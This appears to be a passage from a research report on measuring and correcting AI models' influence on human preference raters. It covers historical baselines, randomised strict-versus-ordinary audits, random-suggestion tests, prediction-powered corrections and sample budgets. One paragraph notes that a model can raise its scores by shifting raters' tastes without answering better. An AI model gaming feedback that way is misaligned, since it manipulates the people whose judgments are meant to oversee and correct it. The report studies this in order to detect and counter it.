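*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930, which is also too early to show what a rater wanted in 2021. When Underwood and colleagues tested models on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, those trained only on historical text were best at assigning high probability to genuine answers from the period. They were much worse than commercial models at writing answers, and no model of either kind was fully persuasive. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura,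 Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people interact with the historical model talkie to study how it changed their views of the past. They caution that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed.

Asking a current model to answer as if it were 2005 is easier but no more reliable. Daryani and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, ten questions from the World Values Survey and named the country and year. In the ten countries that had moved clearly in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the change. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal convincingly in four of the 24 combinations of country and model. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models trained further on period prose could fool an automated judge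 but not human readers.

A reward model fitted to the old comparisons is a more direct substitute, because it was trained on the judgments themselves. It can score today's responses in seconds, and freezing it prevents later changes in taste from affecting it. But the old comparisons cover the output of much weaker models, so the reward model may give a modern response a low score only because the response is unlike anything in its training data. A developer could use the scores to choose which responses people should examine, but shouldn't assume that people in 2021 would have judged the responses the same way.

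### When preferences should change

A baseline set would make a poor training target. No rater in 2021 compared two AI agents that had each spent a day rewriting a company's software, so old labels can't show which one did better. They also reflect the biases of their time, including those of the contractors that companies hired and of the people who used Reddit. Old pairs are far from on-policy. A developer that trained on old labels would teach its model to please raters whose information is now out of date, such as the health advice they had in 2021.

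A more basic objection to treating old judgments as the standard is that people are entitled to change their minds. Research cited by Daryani and colleagues found that values in several former Soviet states shifted towards tradition and security after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. Few people would call the answers people gave after the collapse contaminated. Newspapers, television and search engines have all changed what people expect from good writing, and a taste acquired from chatbots is no less real than one acquired from a newspaper. On this view, if raters have come to like headings, models should give them headings.

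The strongest reply is that raters' choices train the next model, whereas a newspaper's readers don't usually determine how the next edition is written by choosing between two drafts of every article. A model can therefore raise its scores by changing people's tastes, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, without giving better answers. This is a good reason to measure how much of a change came from the model, but not to reverse every change the model caused, because people also learn from chatbots.

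The developer can examine the reasons for changes in raters' preferences, though relabelling can't settle which changes are legitimate. If raters now prefer answers with sources because unsourced ones have misled them, they can explain this to someone who has never used a chatbot, and that person may well agree. If they prefer a closing offer of help and can say only that an answer feels abrupt without one, the preference more likely comes from familiarity. Written reasons are weak evidence of why someone chose a response, so a better test is to show the raters' argument to a new group and see whether it changes their choices.

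If the developer accepts a change, it can then update its rating instructions, with a dated note of the reason, and leave the old labels as they are. If it can't explain a change, it can keep the old instructions and relabel the same pairs a year later. If the share of raters choosing the closing offer has risen from 57% to 63% while the model was adding more of these offers, the developer should find out whether they help anyone before rewarding them again.

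## Measuring the influence that remains and dividing the budget

After cleaning up the rating screen and banning chatbots, a developer still doesn't know how much the model influences the labels. The most direct way to measure this is an experiment that compares labels collected under the project's ordinary conditions with labels collected under much stricter ones. The strict labels can also help correct the ordinary ones, as long as the strict labels are free of the model's influence.

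### Comparing ordinary and strict conditions

Raters in the ordinary condition might work at home with a model's notes on the screen, while those in the strict condition might work in a supervised room with no notes or phones. The software assigns each item to a condition at random. In both conditions, the developer has to record whether the rater chose the response that the model favours, even though raters in the strict condition never learn the model's opinion.

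The developer should also assign raters at random and keep each person in one condition, because AI help can keep affecting raters' judgments after it stops. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI made no fewer errors once they were working alone, and they extended its bias to ambiguous items. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), the bias persisted after the suggestions stopped in one of two tasks and faded in the other. Telling people that the AI can make mistakes reduces the carry-over, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, but using different people for each condition is safer. If the same raters have to work in both conditions, they should do the strict one first.

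Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often raters side with the model takes about 1,570 independent labels per condition, for an 80% chance of finding the shift and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 10-point shift takes only about 390 per condition, but a 2-point shift takes about 9,800.

Labels from the same person aren't fully independent, since someone who trusts the model on one item will probably trust it on the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect:

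design effect = 1 + (labels per rater − 1) × correlation between one rater's labels

With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the number of labels needed from 1,570 to about 3,060. Beck, Eckman and colleagues used a design effect of 1.25 when they planned their study of emission figures, which would raise the number to about 1,960. Recruiting many raters for a few items each is therefore better than recruiting a few raters for many items each.

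The cost depends mostly on how long a label takes. For *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), online workers earned $16 an hour to check ratings of legal evidence, and each task took 11.2 minutes, so it cost about $3. At the same wage, the 54 seconds that Schroeder and colleagues' unaided raters spent on an excerpt would cost 24 cents. Two groups of 1,570 labels each would cost about $9,400 if a label took as long as the legal evidence task, and about $760 if it took as long as the excerpt.

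If the strict condition differs from the ordinary one in several ways, the experiment measures their combined effect. A developer who wants to know which precaution matters can vary each one independently. Beck, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned people to all eight combinations of their three changes. This design tests each change by comparing the half of the sample that received it with the half that didn't, so testing three changes takes no more people than testing one, unless the changes affect each other.

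Checking the reward model's accuracy can't replace this experiment, because accuracy hardly fell when Wu reversed some of the labels. Wu found statistical tests that detect the damage, but they require either training several models or having a reference known to be clean. A set of strict labels is the closest most developers can get to such a reference.

### Suggestions chosen by coin toss

Raters may side with the model more often because its suggestions are good and point out something they had missed, or because they go along with whatever the screen recommends. To separate these effects, the software can recommend A or B at random on a small share of items. A random recommendation contains no information about the responses, so any tendency to follow it comes from the influence of the recommendation itself.

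*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used random advice in a simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, 135 participants saw eight images flash past, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to say which symbol one of them had carried. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer. They reversed 58.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed and 1.2% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy was 53.8%.

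These figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. The robot's advice was random, so the 19-point difference came from the participants, who were probably less sure of their wrong answers. Participants who switched had been less confident beforehand than those who didn't (49 versus 66 out of 100). The task was deliberately hard and participants never learned whether they were right, so raters with a clear preference would probably switch less often.

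Even advice that isn't random can change people's answers with little gain in accuracy. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, people answered general knowledge questions and then saw advice that actually came from earlier participants' answers. The advice was 62.5% accurate, about the same as their own first answers at 62.7%. They switched in 58.3% of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and their final answers were 63.1% accurate.

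The coin toss also works for matters of taste, where there is no accuracy to check. Suppose that raters working alone choose the model's favourite 55% of the time and the other response 45% of the time. When the toss selects the favourite to be recommended, 63% choose it, and when it selects the other response, 53% choose that. Each recommendation adds 8 points, so raters are following it regardless of which response is recommended. If recommending the favourite added 12 points and recommending the other response added 4, raters would be more willing to follow the model's real choice, which suggests that something in the response partly persuaded them.

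The software must choose the suggestion without looking at the rater's own answer. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people guessed which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI always recommended the country they hadn't picked, so its advice was right exactly when the person was wrong. The paper notes that this design can't establish whether people respond to the AI's accuracy.

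The test should also present suggestions the way the project does. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had formed their own judgment first viewed contradictory advice with considerable scepticism. A test that asks raters to answer before seeing a suggestion may therefore underestimate the influence on raters who see suggestions immediately.

Labels from items with random suggestions are no use for training, and raters who see too many bad suggestions will stop trusting the good ones. Limiting random suggestions to about 5% of items reduces both problems. The developer should tell raters afterwards what the test involved.

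### What the tests can't detect

Comparing two conditions reveals only influence that differs between them. If years of chatbot use have made all raters 10 points more likely to choose answers with headings, both groups will show the same shift and the comparison won't detect it. Holdout groups and old judgments can give some evidence about shared exposure, but enlarging the audit can't.

The comparison also doesn't measure the influence of the responses. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, even raters in a supervised room would have chosen the answers containing "AI", because those answers were better.

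Secret chatbot use also cancels out if both groups work at home. An audit should report which routes of influence the strict condition closed and the smallest shift it could have detected. Others can then check a claim such as "no shift of 5 points or more from on-screen suggestions."

### Correcting an average with an audit sample

An audit sample is a small random share of items that people label under the strictest conditions. Besides measuring influence, it can correct for it. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which tried it on several real datasets. In each of them, a confidence interval that treated a model's predictions as the truth missed the correct value. The corrected estimate of an average is

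corrected mean = mean of the cheap labels + mean of (strict − cheap) on the audited items

Suppose a label is 1 if the rater chose the response the model favours and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 10,000 labels from raters with AI help average 0.70. On 500 other items from the same source, the developer collects an assisted label and a strict label from different people. The strict label is lower on 14% of these items and higher on 2%, so the mean difference is −0.12. Adding this to 0.70 gives a corrected mean of 0.58.

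The standard error combines the uncertainty in the two parts. The variance of the assisted labels is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and the variance of the differences is 0.14 + 0.02 − 0.12² = 0.1456, so

standard error = √(0.21/10,000 + 0.1456/500) ≈ 0.018

The 500 strict labels alone would also give an estimate of about 0.58, with a standard error of 0.022. Reducing that error to 0.018 without the assisted labels would take about 780 strict labels. Strict labels cost $5 each, so using the assisted labels saves the developer the $1,400 that 280 more strict labels would cost. There are 10,500 assisted labels, so they would be worth buying for this purpose only if they cost less than about 13 cents each. The correction makes sense only if the assisted labels already exist or the developer needs them anyway.

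A refinement gives the cheap labels a weight, usually between 0 and 1, instead of counting them fully. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the cheap labels are biased. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive the best weight and a rule of thumb that plentiful cheap labels reduce the number of strict labels needed by a share roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.46 and the best weight is about 0.70. With that weight, the standard error falls to 0.0165, which is what about 895 strict labels alone would give.

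These gains depend on how closely the two kinds of label agree. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the weighted version is often only slightly better than using strict labels alone. With a very small audit it can do worse, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few items. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rough minimum for the correlation needed for an improvement, (n/2 − 2)^(−1/2) for n strict labels. This is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.06 for 500.

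This seriously limits the method for matters of taste, because two people often disagree even when nothing has influenced either of them. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. If the strict and assisted labels in the example agreed on only 63% of items, with the same 12-point gap, the unweighted correction would have a standard error of 0.027, which is larger than if we used the strict labels alone. Even the best weight would reduce the number of strict labels needed by only about 5%. The method is much better suited to factual questions, or to averages of several raters' labels on each item.

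The audit sample must also be random, with a known chance of selection for each item. A developer can audit hard items more often, but must then weight each audited item by the inverse of its chance of selection, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains. If the software audits 10% of hard items and 2% of easy ones, each audited easy item counts five times as much as an audited hard one. If raters choose which items to audit, those chances are unknown and the developer can't calculate the weights.

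### Using the correction in training

A developer can learn what raters prefer overall by correcting an average, but a model trains on individual comparisons. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the training penalty. Their method is designed for a large set of comparisons labelled by an AI and a small set labelled by people, but a developer could replace the AI's labels with assisted human labels.

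Their first method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The corrected penalty is

average penalty with cheap labels − average of (penalty with cheap label − penalty with strict label) on pairs that have both

Suppose the model in training gives A a 73% chance of winning a comparison. As with the reward model described earlier, the penalty is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. If the cheap label is A and the strict label is B, this pair adds the difference, 1.00, to the sum used to calculate the correction, which pushes the model away from A. Pairs whose two labels agree add nothing.

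The audited responses may come from a different model than the main source of responses, so each audited pair also gets a weight equal to the probability that the main source would write both answers, divided by the probability that the audited source would. If the main source is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair has a weight of four. The method can't correct for kinds of answer that the audited source almost never writes, because the audit will contain few or none of them.

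Xia and colleagues also assume that the human labels reflect the preferences the developer wants, that these follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the comparisons are independent. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, they prove a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. The part of this limit that depends on the number of human labels scales with √(disagreement rate / human labels). Cutting disagreement between the cheap and human labels from 40% to 10% therefore reduces that part as much as collecting four times as many human labels.

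A second method estimates the probability that people prefer the new model's responses to the old one's, without using the Bradley–Terry formula. It is less sensitive to mistakes in the weights but requires generating new responses throughout training.

In most experiments, Xia and colleagues took a set of comparisons, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and restored the correct label on a random 20% of the pairs. They trained small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how often the models' answers beat a reference. The table gives win rates for the DPO version. For the last three rows, the models generated text at their least random setting.

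| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered about 90% of the loss on summaries and on the first dialogue test. It recovered about 60% in the last row, which is more realistic because a small AI model made the mistakes instead of a random number generator. The second method did less well on summaries. It raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while correct labels would have given 85.3%. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised the win rate to 77.6%.

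These results are encouraging but don't show that the method would remove a model's influence from human feedback. Random reversals weaken a preference without favouring either side, whereas a model's suggestions push labels towards its own choice. Some of the "human" labels also came from AI models, including all those for the second method. Neither method was compared with the obvious alternative of training on the trusted 20% alone, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the other 80% contributed.

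Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out another limit. If a correction has to remove all the bias on average, random error from the strict labels remains however many cheap labels the developer adds. Their method removes only part of the bias when that reduces the total error. With unlimited cheap labels, the best share to remove is

B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias of the cheap labels, S is the variance in the strict labels that the cheap ones can't explain, and n is the number of strict labels. Applied to the earlier average, with a bias of 0.12, this removes 98% of the bias. If the bias were only 0.01 and nothing else changed, it would remove 28%.

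In a simulation with 50 trusted labels and 5,000 cheap ones, this method did better than using the trusted labels alone when the cheap ones were fairly accurate. Frankel and colleagues also tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters. The method may help train a better model, but it deliberately leaves some influence in the data, so a developer who needs to show that feedback is independent should use the full correction.

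### When the strict labels are also influenced

All these corrections move the cheap labels towards the strict ones, so they reproduce any influence that the strict labels contain. Suppose that 55% of raters would choose the model's favourite without any model's influence, but some strict raters secretly use a chatbot, which raises the share among strict labels to 58%. The corrected estimate will then be 58% too, and a larger audit wouldn't fix this.

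One solution is to check the human labels as well as the software's. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a design with three levels: software labels every item, people label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's labels correct the other people's, and the corrected labels then correct the software's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the other people's labels contained useful information.

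A developer could collect 10,000 assisted labels, have people label 1,000 of the same items at home without assistance, and have other people label 250 of those 1,000 in a supervised room. If the assisted labels average 0.70, the home labels average 0.12 lower than the assisted ones, and the room labels average 0.03 lower than the home ones, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.55.

Many projects send an item to an expert only when two raters disagree. Chew and Williams warn that items the raters agree on also need some chance of review. This is especially important for detecting model influence, since two raters who copied the same chatbot will agree.

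The top level still determines what counts as correct, so if everyone in the supervised room has used chatbots for years, their shared habits will affect the estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes combining several imperfect measurements when no trusted label exists. But raters with the same exposure will probably make some of the same mistakes, and collecting more of their labels won't reveal which ones.

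### The measures side by side

No measure in the table deals with every route, and the last three measure or correct influence without preventing it.

| Measure | Route closed | Routes left open | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice | On-screen advice, for the first rating | Responses, secret AI use, exposure | Extra time if raters also review the advice | Good, but mostly from medical tasks such as those of Rosbach and colleagues |
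| More varied or edited responses | Part of the model's control over the choices | Suggestions, secret AI use, exposure | Less relevant training data, editors' time | Moderate, with AI models supplying many of the labels |
| Neutral rating screen | Suggestions, scores and names | Responses, secret AI use, exposure | Raters miss more factual errors | Strong, from randomised experiments |
| Rules, better pay and monitoring | Some secret AI use | Phones, responses, exposure | Wages, privacy, false accusations | Weak for raters who only click |
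| Supervised room | AI use during work | Responses, exposure | Supervisors, room, travel, fewer possible raters | Little direct testing, but the mechanism is simple |
| Raters with little exposure | Some direct exposure | Indirect exposure, responses, secret AI use | Screening, an unusual group of people | Weak |
| Baseline set | None; shows change over time | All, in new labels | Staff time, relabelling | Good for detecting change, weak on its cause |
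| Randomised audit | None; measures routes that differ between conditions | Responses, shared exposure | About 1,570 labels per condition for a 5-point shift | Strong |
| Correction by audit sample | Average effect of routes the strict condition closes | Responses, shared exposure | Strict labels | Strong for averages, early for training |

The neutral screen comes first in almost any budget because it costs little and the evidence for it is strong. How best to spend the rest depends on whether the question has a right answer.

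### Two ways to spend $20,000

Suppose the first project asks which of two answers about medicine doses is correct. Raters see search results and exact quotations but no AI verdict. They take eight minutes per label at $15 an hour, so each label costs $2. Pharmacists take 12 minutes at $50 an hour, so each of their labels costs $10.

| Factual task | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels with search and quotations | 6,000 | $12,000 |
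| Pharmacists' labels on a random sample of the same pairs | 500 | $5,000 |
| Labels on pairs with planted errors and random suggestions | 500 | $1,000 |
| Software and preparation | | $2,000 |

The pharmacists produce the strict labels by checking official dosing documents, without seeing the ordinary labels. Spending the whole budget on pharmacists would buy only 2,000 labels, whereas this plan gives the developer 6,000 pairs for training and an estimate of the errors in them.

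The developer can also compare error rates by topic. If 50 of the audited pairs concern children's doses and the ordinary labels are wrong on about 16% of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough for the developer to notice a topic where raters are doing very badly and send the remaining pairs on it to pharmacists.

In the second project, raters judge which of two condolence letters is kinder. They work alone, with no AI help, and earn $16 an hour. Each label takes them just under four minutes, so it costs $1. A label from the supervised room costs $3, including the supervisor, the room and travel.

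| Matter of taste | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided labels at home, three for each of 4,000 pairs | 12,000 | $12,000 |
| Labels in a supervised room | 1,100 | $3,300 |
| Pairs that differ in one feature, made by human editors | 300 | $1,500 |
| New labels on old pairs, two for each of 1,000 pairs | 2,000 | $2,000 |
| Survey of raters' AI use | 200 raters | $300 |
| Software and preparation | | $900 |

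This plan has no cheap assisted labels to correct, because people disagree too much about taste for such labels to save much money. More of the budget goes to the responses and to exposure, whose influence an audit would not detect. Collecting three labels on each pair also shows where people disagree.

The supervised group can be smaller than 1,570 because the labels from home provide a large comparison group. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% then takes about 1,060 supervised labels, allowing for a design effect of 1.25. All the raters should live near the room and agree in advance to work there, so the developer can choose at random who does. If the two groups side with the model equally often, the developer can cut the supervised share in the next round and spend the money on more varied letters. If raters at home side with it 5 percentage points more often, some of them are probably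 asking a chatbot, and the developer should move more of the work into the room.
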